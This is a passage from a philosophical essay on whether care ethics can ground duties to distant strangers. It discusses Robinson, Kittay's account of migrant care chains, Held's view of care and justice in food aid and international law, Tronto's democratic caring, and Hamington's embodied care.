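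Slote could answer the complaint about judges with his 1999 claim that a good person attends to people rather than standards and leaves judgment to observers. That answer suits the man facing a meat cleaver, who has no time to think, but the woman with £300 has all evening. She already feels for her son, her neighbour and the famine victims, and these feelings conflict. Telling her to feel more would not help, because she could feel more for any of them.

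Pauer-Studer thinks Slote could improve his theory by letting people reflect critically on their own feelings. Her model is Hume, who said that we correct our sympathies by taking up "some steady and general points of view". In one of his examples, which Baier cites, we feel more warmly about a faithful servant than about Marcus Brutus, who died long ago, but we can allow for this and need not judge the servant more virtuous. Hume was writing about how we judge people's characters, but the woman could do something similar when deciding how much money to send. She might notice that her neighbour moved her more than the letter did partly because the neighbour was standing at the door, and ask whether the letter deserved more attention than she had given it. But she would then be correcting for immediacy, which Slote says rightly strengthens her obligations, and she might well end up giving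 more than he thinks she has to.

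## Do we already stand in relations with distant strangers?

Noddings and Slote both begin with one person and ask how far her concern for others can reach. In *Globalizing Care* (1999), the political scientist Fiona Robinson argues that this question wrongly assumes separate individuals who have nothing to do with distant people until they choose to care about them. She thinks trade, migration and power already connect us to many of those people, and that we should ask instead what these relations are like and whom they leave out.

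Suppose the woman who had £300 for school fees bought her son a school shirt made by a seamstress in Dhaka. The two women have never met, but the shirt was cheap partly because the seamstress earns so little, and if enough customers went elsewhere she would lose her job. If this counts as a "present relation", it satisfies the condition Noddings placed on obligation in 1984, and the mother owes the seamstress something whether or not she feels anything for her. Noddings would surely say it doesn't count, because the seamstress has never addressed the mother and couldn't complete the mother's caring. So whether we already stand in relations with distant strangers depends largely on what Robinson means by a relation.

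### Which relations make us who we are?

Robinson's theory rests on a relational ontology, an account of what exists in which relations partly make people who they are and so come before separate individuals. In an article on women's work under globalisation, Robinson (2006) writes that care ethics "begins from an ontology of fully relational subjects".

The idea is easiest to accept for small children. A girl learns to speak because people speak to her, and if another family had brought her up, she would have different loyalties and fears, and perhaps a different language. These relationships shape her before she can choose them. Many theories of justice ignore this, because they ask what terms independent adults would agree to. Robinson came to care ethics partly out of impatience with such theories. In a later interview, Ethics of Care's *Fiona Robinson* (2014), she recalls that as a doctoral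 student she found most of the literature on global justice "very abstract, individualist, contractualist and apolitical".

The seamstress is a harder case. Her work affects what the boy wears, but he would hardly be a different person if his mother had used another shop. Robinson could say that the relations that matter here are between large groups. The boy's schooling and health depend on his country's wealth, which depends in part on cheap labour abroad, and the seamstress's life depends even more on what people in richer countries buy. This is true, but it explains what the boy has better than who he is. On this account, the seamstress is also replaceable in a way his mother is not, because many others could have sewn the shirt without changing him.

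The claim that relations make people who they are therefore helps Robinson less with distant strangers than with families. But to reject the picture of unconnected people deciding whether to start caring, she only needs the weaker claim that we and distant people already affect each other. The boy's mother can't choose to have nothing to do with the women who make cheap shirts, because she affects them, however slightly, whether she buys a shirt or refuses to.

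Robinson calls her version of care ethics "critical" because it examines whether such relations are fair. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview* (2009), she says that care ethics has to consider not only how much people need care but also power, including why most people who do care work are women, why so many are poor or migrants, and why the work is unpaid or among the worst paid. By 2014 she was describing care ethics as mainly a critical theory, which examines how an arrangement came about and whom it benefits, rather than a normative one, which is about what people ought to do.

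But she still needs normative claims. In the same 2014 interview, she says that care ethics seeks equitable solutions that don't exploit anyone. To apply that standard, she has to know what people owe one another, and she can't work that out from facts about who is related to whom.

### Food, illness and the limits of rights

*Globalizing Care* sets care ethics against the leading traditions of international ethics. One of Robinson's main targets is cosmopolitanism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing whatever country they live in. She agrees with cosmopolitans that duties don't stop at borders, but in the *Ethics & International Affairs* interview she objects that they rely on a universal idea of the "human", usually with a set of liberal rights attached, when people in different circumstances suffer different harms. She also says that the universal duty to care proposed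 by other theorists isn't quite what she means.

Robinson gives the example of a right to food. Suppose a government recognises this right and delivers a sack of grain to every household. Somebody still has to cook the grain and decide who eats first. If a mother serves her husband and sons and lives on what they leave, the delivery has done little for her, although the government can say it has honoured her right. Robinson concludes that rights are "hollow" unless people also have fair and well-resourced relations of care.

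The example is good, but a cosmopolitan could use it too. An official discovers that the mother goes hungry by measuring what each member of the household eats, and that means counting her as an individual. Someone who asked only how the household was doing might miss her hunger. We can accept that relations partly make us who we are and still insist that each person's hunger counts separately. Robinson's objection works against people who think a right is satisfied once the grain arrives, but a sensible defender of rights needn't think that.

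Robinson makes a related criticism of "human security", an idea scholars usually trace to a 1994 United Nations report. Supporters of the idea wanted governments to protect individuals from want and fear, not only states from attack. Robinson thinks this was progress, particularly for women who face violence at home, but she says it still treats people as if they lived alone. *The Ethics of Care* (Robinson, 2011) develops this criticism, with chapters on the global care and sex economies and on humanitarian intervention.

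Robinson's most persuasive case is HIV/AIDS. Officials who treat the epidemic as a threat to individuals count infections and deaths, but somebody also has to nurse each patient. Most of this nursing is what she calls "unlinked" care, in which a woman looks after a sick relative at home without help from a community scheme or a national health service. The woman may already have children and a job outside the house, and nursing leaves her less time to earn money or study. In the worst-affected countries, very old women bring up grandchildren whose parents have died. A programme that supplied drugs but no help with nursing would not address much of this.

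The case also shows why exclusion matters so much to Robinson, who gave it a chapter in 1999. The woman at the bedside keeps a family going and helps hold a community together, yet she gets no wage and nothing from the health service. Robinson would say that this woman is still inside social relations. Her government, her relatives and perhaps her country's foreign creditors all depend on her unpaid work.

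Robinson says that scholars of humanitarian intervention concentrate on the moment when a government must decide whether to send troops into another country. She would rather ask why the need arose, and suggests that it might arise less often if people at every level had been able to give and receive adequate care. She may be right about prevention, but this doesn't help a minister who must respond to a massacre that has already begun. Robinson accepts that the debate over whether to intervene is still important.

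### A chain of households

Robinson's claim about existing relations is most convincing when a distant stranger works in our own homes. This happens in a global care chain, a series of households linked by migration in which a worker cares for a family abroad while someone else cares for her own. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild described one that begins in Los Angeles, and the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay uses it in *The Moral Harm of Migrant Carework* (2009) to work out what is wrong with such chains. The paper draws on studies from around 2000.

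A family in Los Angeles hires Vicky Diaz as a live-in domestic worker to look after a young child. Diaz has a college degree and used to teach in a school in the Philippines, where she has left her five children. Women like her can earn far more as nannies in a rich country than in any job at home, even a higher-status one. She told an interviewer that she was depressed, and that the best she could do without her own children was to give all her love to the child she was looking after.

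Sometimes a grandmother looks after the families that such women leave behind, and sometimes the mother hires another woman to do it. By Kittay's figures, a nanny who earns $400 a week abroad is likely to pay her own domestic worker about $50. If that worker also has small children, she may have to leave them with an older daughter, who gets nothing. Each household deals with its shortage of care by hiring someone poorer, and the last household in the chain can't afford to hire anybody.

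The parents in Los Angeles will probably never meet the hired woman's children. But the parents' working hours help determine who gives those children breakfast, so they are connected with the children much more closely than a shopper is with a seamstress. In 2006, Robinson listed the conditions that have multiplied women's care work around the world, including the migration of care workers from poor countries to rich ones, the relocation of production, ageing populations, and illness caused by epidemics, disasters and war.

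Governments are also involved. The sociologist Rhacel Parreñas compares care chains with the way colonial powers took raw materials from their colonies. Kittay thinks poor countries lose care, or the money it is worth, in three ways. First, a government in debt cuts spending on schools and clinics to pay foreign creditors. Second, women go abroad, often to earn enough for private schooling because the public schools have got worse. Third, the government taxes the money they send home and uses some of it to pay the creditors.

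Even so, many of the people involved gain. Kittay quotes the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who says that the migrant enjoys her new independence, her children and their grandmothers are happy together, and the employer can work without feeling that she neglects her own child. Kittay finds this picture too rosy but partly true. In research she cites, money from relatives abroad was associated with a rise in school enrolment from 35% to 54% for girls and from 73% to 78% for boys, and with a fall in the girls' dropout rate from 56% to 25%. As Kittay quotes them, these figures don't separate families whose mother had left from those whose father had, and a defender of mothers' migration would need that distinction.

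### What the mothers lose

Kittay thinks familiar theories of justice fail to capture the harm because they assess each party separately. The Philippines loses carers but gains foreign income. Diaz risks exploitation but may gain some independence, and may have left a bad marriage. Her children lose her company but stay in school longer. In each case, a defender of the arrangement can argue that the gain outweighs the loss.

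Kittay locates the harm in the relationship between mother and child. She argues that a young child's sense of who he is depends on the particular person who feeds and comforts him. Diaz can telephone and write, but a small boy knows his mother mainly through daily care, and absences of ten years or more are common. Mothers in the studies said that they no longer recognised their children, or that their children didn't recognise them. Kittay says the arrangement produces a "compound fracture" because it damages a relationship that ought to last, while the nanny also forms a relationship with the child she looks after, whom she will eventually have to leave.

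Relational ontology explains more here than it did with the seamstress, because these relationships do form people. But I doubt that Kittay needs it to identify the harm. Someone who thinks only about individuals can see that a boy who has forgotten his mother's face has lost something, and that she has too. Kittay would answer that such a person will then weigh these losses against the school fees, and the fees will seem to outweigh them. But relational ontology doesn't prevent this either. A broken relationship may be a very serious harm and still be better than the alternative, and many of the mothers evidently thought it was. They told interviewers that they deeply regretted being away, but that the greatest obstacle to caring properly for their families was lack of money, not distance.

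This testimony leads Kittay to revise her account of what the mothers have a right to. She first considers a right to give care to, and receive it from, the particular person who matters, face to face. This would imply that mothers who work abroad are not caring for their children, which the mothers deny. She then defines caring more loosely, as attending, for someone's own sake, to interests they can't meet alone. A mother who sends money home for her children's sake clearly does this. But if the right protects only this kind of caring, nobody has violated it, and so there is no harm.

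So Kittay adds what she calls *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. By this she means that anyone who cares hands-on for a dependent person has a right to enough support to do it without sacrificing her own urgent needs. Nobody had given Diaz this support, so she could pay for her children's upbringing or raise them herself, but not both.

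I think this is the best part of Kittay's argument, because she locates the wrong in the choice Diaz faced and not in what she chose. If a wealthy diplomat takes a post abroad for ten years and leaves her children with their grandmother, her relationship with them may suffer just as badly, but she could have stayed at home and fed them. She may have made a mistake, and the children may have good reason to resent it, but nobody has denied her the right to care.

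Part of the harm also depends on what people expect of mothers. Studies in the Philippines found that fathers often avoided taking over an absent mother's work, and that children felt more abandoned when a mother left than they otherwise might. If fathers did their share, the separation would still hurt, but presumably less. Kittay also thinks migration threatens the mother's self-respect. The woman in Los Angeles can still think of herself as a good mother because she has hired Diaz, who has to convince her own children over the telephone that she hasn't given her love to someone else.

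Kittay's remedies include better pay, immigration rules that let workers go home regularly, and a fairer division of care between men and women. She doubts that any of these would be enough while some countries are so much poorer than others. She says that international institutions must guarantee the right to care, but leaves open whether the countries that receive migrants have corresponding duties.

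### Who has to act?

Heier (2018) is sympathetic to care ethics, but admits in *The relevance of critical insights of postcolonial theory to a political take on care ethics* to being able to turn almost anything, such as clothes from sweatshops, into a story about relationships and the responsibilities that come with them. This is awkward for Robinson, because if everyone is related to everyone, my relationship to a seamstress can't explain why I should do something for her in particular.

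A connection can also be bad. A burglar affects the family he robs, and they affect him if their alarm goes off, but nobody would call this a caring relation. Robinson can agree, since she says that many existing relations are exploitative. The burglar still owes it to the family to stop and give back what he took. In the same way, parents who underpay a nanny, or refuse to let her go home for her mother's funeral, owe her better treatment because of what they are doing to her. Existing relations therefore create some duties to strangers, and Robinson is right that a rich person may have such duties before ever thinking about charity.

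These duties don't cover everyone who needs help. When Singer wrote about the refugees from East Bengal, a donor in London had a fairly clear historical connection with them, because Britain had ruled Bengal until 1947. A donor in Zurich had a much weaker one, since Switzerland never had colonies, but it would be strange to tell the refugees that they had little claim on the Swiss. Robinson might reply that the refugees' exclusion from the world's wealth is itself a relation, and that Switzerland belongs to the system that excludes them. But the people of an island that has never traded with anyone would still need food after an earthquake, even though nobody's exclusion of them caused their hunger.

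The philosopher Stephanie Collins proposes a "dependency principle" that assigns duties based on who can meet an important need. It covers the islanders, because somebody can send them food even if nobody has dealt with them before. It also covers Singer's pond, because the passer-by can save the child, though he has no other connection with her.

The two approaches also give different answers about Diaz's family. Suppose her children badly need to see her and a return flight costs $1,500. Her employers could pay, and so could the childless couple next door, who are equally rich and have never hired anyone. If only the ability to help matters, both couples seem to have the same duty. Most people would say the employers should pay first, because Diaz is away from her children for their benefit. Robinson's approach explains this better. But if the employers refuse and nobody can make them pay,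 the children still need to see her just as much, and it isn't absurd to think the neighbours should then do something.

It seems best, then, to use both. Anyone able to meet an important need can have a duty to do so, and existing relations help to determine who should act first and who owes compensation. But this makes Robinson's answer less distinctive. Without appealing to generosity, she can explain what the rich owe to distant people they have harmed or exploited. Any duty to other distant people, though, has to come from their need and somebody's power to meet it, which is close to Singer's view.

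Robinson could reply that she never meant to provide a rule for assigning duties, since her theory is mainly critical. That would be consistent, but the boy's mother still wouldn't know what to do about the shirt. If she stops buying from the company, the seamstress may lose her job. She might do better to find out what the women in the factory are asking for and support that. Care ethics is useful here because it requires her to listen before deciding what they need, and some of the worst things powerful people have done to distant strangers began when they failed to listen.

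### When rulers claim to care

Colonial governments had many relations with distant people, and they often presented these as relations of care. The philosopher Uma Narayan raised this problem for care ethics in 1995. She wrote that care ethicists are right to insist on needs and relationships, but that care discourse "needs to worry about who defines these often contested terms". *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* (2015), which discusses her criticism, adds that colonisers treated their differences from the people they ruled as signs of those people's inferiority, then used that supposed inferiority as a reason to protect them.

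Suppose a missionary takes a boy from his village to a boarding school, forbids him to speak his own language, and sincerely believes he is rescuing him. He may give the boy years of patient attention and give up many of his own comforts. Noddings would call this projection, and she would be right, but the missionary won't recognize it. He can attribute the boy's crying to homesickness, and if the boy later thanks him, he will take that as proof that he was right.

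Later critics have extended the complaint to care ethicists. *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* reports the objection that Gilligan based her account of care on interviews with white middle-class women and didn't consider how other women's experience might differ. For many women of colour, care had long included paid work in other people's homes, so a theory that treats care as private and unpaid leaves out much of what they did. The article also finds that care ethicists say too little about race when they discuss whom philosophers have excluded from morality.

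Robinson has counted Narayan's position among those "troubled by" or "hostile" to the ethics of care. *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* reads Narayan more generously, as offering a conditional alliance. This seems the better reading of the remark about contested terms, because someone who thought care ethics was worthless would have little reason to worry about who defines its terms.

Robinson's reply draws on the critical part of her theory. Colonial rule was a relation of power, and an ethics concerned with power should condemn it whatever the rulers said about their motives. She noticed a similar problem with human security, and in 2009 she reported a common complaint that this potentially radical idea had become an excuse for military intervention. Her objection to applying one set of values everywhere also fits this reply, as does her comment that care ethics taught her to be patient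 and listen properly to others. She has linked her relational ontology to *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that people become persons through other people, which suggests that the ontology isn't only a Western invention.

Robinson continued in this direction in the 2018 article *Care ethics and International Relations*, where she argues that care ethics offers a way forward for critics of moral rationalism, roughly the attempt to settle moral questions by reasoning to principles that hold for everyone. She does this by discussing conflict, the body and the "pluriverse", the idea that there are many worlds, each with its own ways of knowing and living. Her Carleton University staff page, *Robinson, Fiona*, lists later work on feminist foreign policy and a 2024 collection, *Decentering Epistemologies and Challenging Privilege*, which she edited with Sophie Bourgault and Maggie FitzGerald.

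The care chain gives her a further answer. Noddings's donor and Singer's donor both live in rich countries and wonder what to do for needy people far away. But in Los Angeles the care goes in the other direction, when a woman from a poor country looks after a rich family's child while her own children go without her. If we ask only how the rich might care for distant strangers, we forget how much care those strangers already provide. Once we notice this, it is much harder to see them as helpless, and so harder to justify ruling them for their own good.

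This is a good reply to the charge that care ethicists must see poor people as dependants, but it doesn't fully answer Narayan's question about who decides what people need. A colonial official can listen to villagers for weeks, agree that their customs are part of another world, and still build the dam he had already planned. For this reason, *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* argues that finding non-Western versions of relational ontology isn't enough. It argues that care ethicists have idealised relationships and need to include inequality in their account of them. It recommends humility and warns against assuming that the stronger party can take up the weaker party's point of view.

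Humility would help, but it still leaves the decision with the official. The article also notes that postcolonial feminists tend to value rights more than care ethicists do, and I think they are right. Robinson's complaint that rights are hollow without care is hard to accept if you are a live-in nanny who speaks little of the local language, has no family nearby and depends on her employers for her visa. They may be fond of her and call her one of the family. If they ask her to work every Sunday, a legal right to a day off will protect her even if they have stopped listening to her.

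## Can citizens and states care across borders?

A live-in nanny's right to a day off protects her only if somebody enforces it. An official must take her complaint seriously, and voters must be willing to pay the official, even though the nanny may come from a country they know nothing about. In *Care and Justice in the Global Context*, Held (2004) argues that all rights depend in this way on other people's care.

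The American philosopher Virginia Held shares Robinson's view that relations partly make us who we are, but she says more about how care and justice fit together. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), she describes relations of care that begin in the family and become thinner as they extend to fellow citizens and eventually to everyone.

### Care as a practice and as a value

As a practice, care is the work of looking after people, together with the standards we use to judge that work. The carer has to meet needs effectively, but Held thinks the carer's motives matter too. Diemut Bubeck defines care as meeting, face to face, needs that people can't meet themselves, whatever the carer feels. Held thinks this definition fails because it gives the care of someone who feeds and hugs a child while secretly wishing him dead as much moral worth as a loving parent's.

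As a value, care lets us judge relations between people by whether they trust and respond to each other or whether one is exploiting the other. Unlike Slote, Held doesn't treat care mainly as a motive, because she thinks this makes it easy to forget the work of caring and who does most of it. She also rejects Bubeck's condition that care be face-to-face, since it would exclude a person in a rich country who helps someone in a poor one without meeting her. Her examples of care include dressing a wound, putting up curtains to make a room private, and arranging food aid for families half a world away.

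Held therefore has a harder task than Slote, who requires only that a donor have the right motive. Held requires a good motive, effective work and a relation between the people involved, and she thinks all three are possible at a distance.

### Why rights might need care

The thinner relations begin in local groups. People who join one to save a historic building, or to send a football team to play in the next county, develop some feeling for one another and want to keep the group going for its own sake. Fellow citizens who never meet feel less, but usually enough to trust one another and live under the same laws. Held thinks rights depend on these weak ties.

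1. A legal system can protect people's rights only if most of those who live under it are willing to respect one another's rights.
2. They will be willing only if they see one another as members of the same group.
3. Seeing people as members of one's group involves caring about them, at least a little.

So respect for rights presupposes care. Held directs the argument at social contract theorists, who ask what principles strangers would agree to. She replies that these people aren't really strangers, because they must decide whom to seek agreement with before they can agree on any terms. The ethnic wars and secessions of the 1990s showed how hard that decision can be.

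Premise (3) is the most doubtful. After a civil war, two communities that hate each other may accept the same courts because both are tired of fighting. Held could say that such a peace is fragile, but habit and fear of punishment also sustain much ordinary law. Her better answer is that people who bargain from self-interest have no reason to include anyone too weak to threaten them. A hungry farmer on another continent can't threaten a voter in Ohio, so the voter needs some other motive to respect the farmer's rights. That motive could be a belief in universal principles, as Kant would hope. Held doubts that such beliefs move enough people, and the history of strong groups exploiting weak ones gives her some support.

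None of this means that people have rights only if others care about them. Held says that we ought to respect everyone's rights, but that "first of all" we ought to develop the capacity to care about all others as human beings like ourselves.

### Does care come before justice?

Held calls caring relations "the wider and deeper context" in which people seek justice. Within that context, she gives justice priority in limited domains such as law. Nursery staff should mainly aim to look after the children, while also treating them fairly. Legislators dividing a police budget among towns should be concerned about victims of crime, but their main aim is a fair division, with more money for towns where crime is worse. She objects only when philosophers model all of morality on law.

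Held's main reason for putting care first is that there can be care without justice, as in many traditional families, but no justice without care, since nobody survives infancy without it. This shows that care is necessary, but not that it is more important. Held recognizes the difficulty, noting that theories of distributive justice presuppose moderate scarcity, which nobody thinks is morally better than plenty. In the book she says only that she is "starting to think" that the factual priority of care has a moral counterpart. Care, unlike scarcity, is good, but when care and justice conflict, knowing that care had to exist first doesn't tell us which should give way.

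Held discusses a father who threatens to disown his daughter unless she marries the man he has chosen. She says the daughter may reasonably put her right to choose above her tie to her father, and adds that his threat is a failure of care as well as justice. That is true, but the daughter would need the same right even if her father were affectionate, made no threats and sincerely believed he knew best.

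The division into domains is easier to defend than the general priority of care, but using it requires knowing which domain a question belongs to. That is fairly clear for nurseries and police budgets, but much less clear for relations between countries.

### What Held asks of states, markets and international bodies

Realists in international relations hold that each state pursues its own interests in a world without a government, so it should build up its power and avoid depending on others. Held thinks an exaggerated ideal of masculinity encourages this view by making leaders and voters afraid of seeming soft. Her examples are the American invasion of Iraq and the American rejection of the Kyoto treaty on climate change. She wants states to build trust, listen to one another's concerns and take responsibility for the environment. She also wants women to share in decisions about armies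 and diplomacy, and men to share in caring work.

Held would confine markets to a smaller part of life, because they encourage people to treat one another as replaceable. She wants economic development to meet needs and enable everyone to receive care. She says that when Central and Eastern European countries opened their economies to the global market, many women lost state-funded maternity care and childcare, and private firms that wanted to avoid paying for such benefits became reluctant to employ them.

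For the present, Held supports international law and human rights, and says that international bodies should carry out any policing, not a superpower acting alone. In *Morality, Care, and International Law* (2011), she defends existing law because it respects weak states and helps to prevent war. She thinks it was roughly right about Rwanda, where it would have allowed outside forces to stop the genocide, and about Iraq, where it prohibited the invasion. *Protecting the World* (2020), which considers what Held's and Tronto's views imply for military intervention, raises the worry that states may treat themselves as exceptions to international law. Held's respect for law is a useful safeguard against this, and the paper concludes that an ethic of care can overcome the problem.

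In the longer run, Held hopes that voluntary organisations and contacts between people in different countries will make legal enforcement less necessary. Someone who had never heard of care ethics could support most of these proposals on grounds of justice or prudence. Held wouldn't mind, but she suggests that arguments from care may sometimes succeed where arguments from justice have failed. Her example is the subsidies that rich governments pay to their agribusinesses, which leave farmers in poor countries unable to compete. Campaigns against these subsidies have made little progress, and she says appeals to care would be "no more utopian" and might work better.

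It isn't obvious that they would. A minister could defend the subsidies by saying he cares about the farmers in his constituency, whom he has known for years and who depend on him. On Held's account, his relation with them is thicker than his relation with farmers in Mali. An argument about fair trade seems better suited to this dispute, because closeness wouldn't count as a reason for the subsidies.

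### Nine thousand tonnes of grain

Held is clear that members of rich societies have a responsibility to relieve hunger. She cites a United Nations report for 2004, which put the number of chronically hungry people at 852 million, 18 million more than in 2000.

Suppose a drought has ruined the harvest in a district of 100,000 people. A rich country's government offers 9,000 tonnes of grain, enough to give everyone half a kilo a day for six months. If it acts from a duty of justice, it sends the grain because these people have a right to food, or because it would be unfair for them to starve while others have plenty. It must send enough, and the agency that distributes the grain must not favour anyone. Relief workers already think in roughly these terms. Houbeish (2021) writes in *Humanitarian Communication Through the Lens of Feminist Ethics of Care* that the principles the Red Cross proclaimed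 in 1965, including impartiality, still govern humanitarian action. An impartial agency gives the same ration to families that support the local governor and families that oppose him. The donor seems to have done its duty once every household has its share.

Held would expect more. She imagines a welfare programme that pays people everything justice requires, although the taxpayers despise them and nobody checks whether they are any better off. She says we could still call it callous and uncaring. Food aid can be like this. A donor practising care would find out whether the families can cook the grain, whether the way they had to queue humiliated them, and whether free grain has ruined nearby farmers who still had some to sell. Held accepts that relief sometimes does more harm than good.

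The donor would also ask who does the farming, because a donor who discusses next year's seed only with landowning men may never speak to the people who will plant it. According to figures Held cites, women did 40% to 80% of agricultural work in the developing world by the 1980s. But in the mid-1990s, women in Africa received less than 10% of the credit that banks gave to small farmers.

As with Robinson's sack of grain, a defender of justice could say most of this in terms of fairness, for instance that it is unfair to refuse women credit. Held thinks the motives still differ, because the just donor helps to avoid unfairness and the caring donor responds to the needs themselves. The difference will matter little to a hungry family, except that a donor who wants them to be well has a reason to keep asking about their needs after giving what fairness requires.

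It is also hard to judge a government by its motives. Some members of parliament may vote for the grain out of concern, and others because farmers in their constituencies have a surplus to sell. If we judge governments as Held judged the person who fed a child while wishing him dead, aid motivated by the surplus would be poor care, though it should still be sent. Held would do better to look at the motives of particular citizens and officials. She does say that people who want governments to deal with hunger can still be caring, because their care leads them to support the effort and see that it works.

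Now suppose the drought has hit two districts equally hard. The donor's agency has worked in one for ten years and knows many of the families, but nobody from the donor country has ever worked in the other. If relations of care decide who gets the grain, the first district may get all of it, whereas justice requires the donor to divide it equally. Held can side with justice here, since dividing grain between districts is much like dividing a police budget between towns. Care would then guide how each half reaches the people who need it. This is sensible, but the second district then gets its grain because of justice, not because of any relation with the donor. Held could still say that someone had to care about those people enough to count them at all.

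### Can the hungry answer?

Berges (2015), in *Care and Global Justice*, is sure that we need to care for distant others, but asks whether an ethics that emphasises one-to-one relationships leaves room for it. The difficulty appears in Held's 2004 article, which says that we can develop "caring relations for persons who are suffering deprivation" in distant parts of the world. A page later, Held says that recipients sustain caring relations by responding, as a child does with a look of satisfaction or a patient with a smile. A distant donor sees neither response. Held's "for" may be significant, since we normally speak of a relation *with* someone, and a relation *for* someone sounds more like a feeling.

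In the book, she says that recipients respond in this way "in normal cases". A severely mentally ill person may be unable to, and then the carer may be trying to form a relation or "must imagine a relation". This doesn't help much with the drought. A nurse can see whether such a patient eats or grows calmer, even if he never acknowledges her, but a donor who only imagines a relation has nothing to correct her mistakes. Colonial officials who believed they were caring for their subjects presumably imagined a relation too. An imagined relation also exists only in the carer's mind, which makes it very like the motive that Held thought insufficient when Slote proposed it.

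The people in the district can respond, and although the donor can't hear them, an organisation could pass on what they say. An article from Alternatives Humanitaires applies Tronto's phases of care to humanitarian work. It argues that in the last phase, care-receiving, the recipients' involvement is crucial for finding out whether aid workers identified the right needs and met them. Suppose the agency's staff visit after a month, and the women tell them that they can't use whole maize because the only mill has no fuel. The staff report this, the donor pays for flour instead, and the next month the women can see that somebody listened. This is much slower than what happens between a mother and a baby, but it also tells the carer whether she has got it right.

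Agencies depend on donors for money, so they have an incentive to send photographs of smiling children and leave out the mill. Held wants people in rich countries to listen "as in friendship", and in 2011 she said that care ethics attends as closely to recipients' points of view as to carers'. But if an agency ignores a hungry woman, she can't stop taking the maize the way she could stop calling a friend who ignored her. Her complaints would carry more weight if an independent body could end the agency's contract after receiving enough of them.

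Even an honest report can't complete a caring relation in Noddings's sense, because the woman may know nothing about the donor except the flag on the sack. Held's account is less demanding. She says only that responses sustain caring relations, and she allows those relations to be weak. On her account, an aid programme that runs for years and changes when recipients complain could count as a caring relation between two groups of people. A single gift to a disaster fund might feed just as many people, but it probably couldn't count as a caring relation.

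### Would voters accept the responsibility?

A programme that runs for years needs voters who will keep paying for it. Tronto (2013) says in *Democratic Caring and Global Responsibilities for Care* that Robinson's approach to human security can't bring about real change until citizens of democracies accept it as reasonable. "Taking citizens as they are, this seems unlikely," she writes. She agrees with Held that it would be good if voluntary organisations created ties of care across borders, but thinks it "too optimistic" to expect them and good will to solve a problem that national laws and policies help to cause.

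Tronto describes the nation state as a container for care. Rich states restrict benefits and keep outsiders out, but they also let in migrants, often without legal status, who look after citizens' children and parents for low pay. Citizens benefit from this, and when their own jobs are insecure they resent anything that outsiders receive. So besides lacking information about distant people, citizens have an interest in not asking who bears the burden of their care.

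This is a bigger problem for Held than for Singer. If voters reject Singer's argument, he can say that they are mistaken and their duty is unchanged. Held can say that too, but she has also argued that rights aren't respected where people don't care. If Tronto is right about citizens, Held's theory implies that distant people can expect little from international law.

Held can reply that voters need to care only a little. She says that the care political institutions require "may be quite minimal", and in a passage that Tronto quotes, she calls global relations "wide but shallow". Most taxpayers don't feel strongly about strangers at the other end of their country, yet they help pay for those strangers' schools. Noddings expected many people to accept an extra 1% in tax for aid. But shallow concern weakens easily, and voters who accept an aid budget may want to cut it first when money is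 short.

People may also come to care more as they deal with one another. Held cites Anne-Marie Slaughter, who describes networks of officials from different countries who work together on problems such as food safety. Slaughter thinks these networks build trust and give their members a good reputation to protect. Held's own account of how states began may be better evidence. She says force determined most of their borders and fraud usually played a large part. If people in such states now care enough to respect one another's rights, much of that care must have developed after their rulers had put them under common laws. This helps Held against Tronto, because citizens can change. But it weakens her claim that care comes before law, since the law seems to have come first in these cases.

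Tronto doesn't think we should give up either. She wants democracies to give everyone a say in how they allocate caring responsibilities. She adds a fifth phase to her four phases of care, "caring with", in which people come to rely on one another's care over time and so develop trust and solidarity. She would also give citizenship to anyone in a relationship of care with a citizen. Vicky Diaz, the nanny in Los Angeles, would become a citizen because of the child she looks after. Her five children in the Philippines would then seem to qualify because she cares for them, and then so would the woman who looks after them while she is away. Tronto admits that for now the proposal would do little more than provoke discussion. Voters who resent an aid budget would be unlikely to accept it.

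Nor would it help the people in the drought district, who have no relationship of care with any citizen of the donor country. Held's view that justice works within a setting of care suggests something more modest for them. When voters' concern is high, perhaps after a famine has been in the news, they could press parliament to fix the aid budget by law as a share of national income. Officials would then have to send grain even in years when few voters were thinking about it. A later parliament could repeal the law, so the grain would still depend on voters caring, but they would only need to care enough to leave the law alone.

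## What does bodily presence add to care?

An aid worker in the drought district can see that a child has become too weak to cry, while a voter in the donor country learns of it only if somebody reports it. Kamm imagined people who could see over long distances, to separate seeing someone from being near them. Slote's notion of immediacy also depends largely on what a person perceives. But a carer who is near someone can do much more than see her.

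Suppose a nurse visits an old man with lung disease every Tuesday. He says he is fine, but she notices a pile of dirty dishes and guesses that he gets too breathless to stand at the sink. He can interrupt her or turn his face away, and she can respond at once. She can wash the dishes and steady him if he stumbles, though she may also catch his cold. After a year, she knows how he normally breathes and he can count on her visits.

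When a nurse is physically with a man she cares for, she can notice a need he hasn't stated, and the two can address and answer each other. She can also act directly, she exposes herself to some loss or harm, and over time they both form habits. If she moves to another city, which of these remain depends on how she stays in touch.

| | Letter | Telephone call | Video call | Text exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
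| Perceiving an unstated need | Very little | Breathing, tone, silences | Also face and posture, within the frame | Wording and delays |
| Addressing and answering | Slowly | At once | At once, with nods and expressions | Quickly, if both keep replying |
| Acting directly | Through words only | Through words only | Through words only | Through words only |
| Exposure to cost or harm | Time and worry | Time and distress | Time and distress | Time and distress |
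| Habits over time | Yes, if they keep writing | Yes, if calls are regular | Yes, if calls are regular | Yes, if the same people continue |

From a distance, a nurse can do a good deal with words, such as talking a man through using his inhaler, but if he falls she has to send someone else.

It is less clear that exposure to harm matters in itself. A nurse who has had a flu vaccination doesn't care less about her patients than one who hasn't. Running a risk for a patient may show him how much he matters to her, but she could also show this by answering his telephone call at three in the morning. Distance does make it easier for her to avoid him. Noddings thought the stranger at the door had such a strong claim partly because he had come to the carer in person. A nurse who doesn't answer her patient's call has also refused him, though she can more easily tell herself that she hasn't.

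### Washing a child's hair

The American philosopher Maurice Hamington gives the body a larger part in care than Noddings, Slote, Robinson or Held does. Hamington (2004) argues in *Embodied Care* that human bodies are "built to care". He means that people can care because their bodies can perceive, move and attend, among other things, not that everyone will care well. He takes his account of these capacities from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who studied how we experience the world through our bodies.

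Hamington's theory has three connected parts. Caring knowledge is what the body knows about care, much of which the carer couldn't put into words. His example is washing his small daughter's hair, when he conveyed care through touch and posture without having to speak. Caring habits store and express this knowledge. He thinks we learn these habits by being cared for, so his daughter was also learning how to look after someone. Caring imagination then extends what we have learned to other people.

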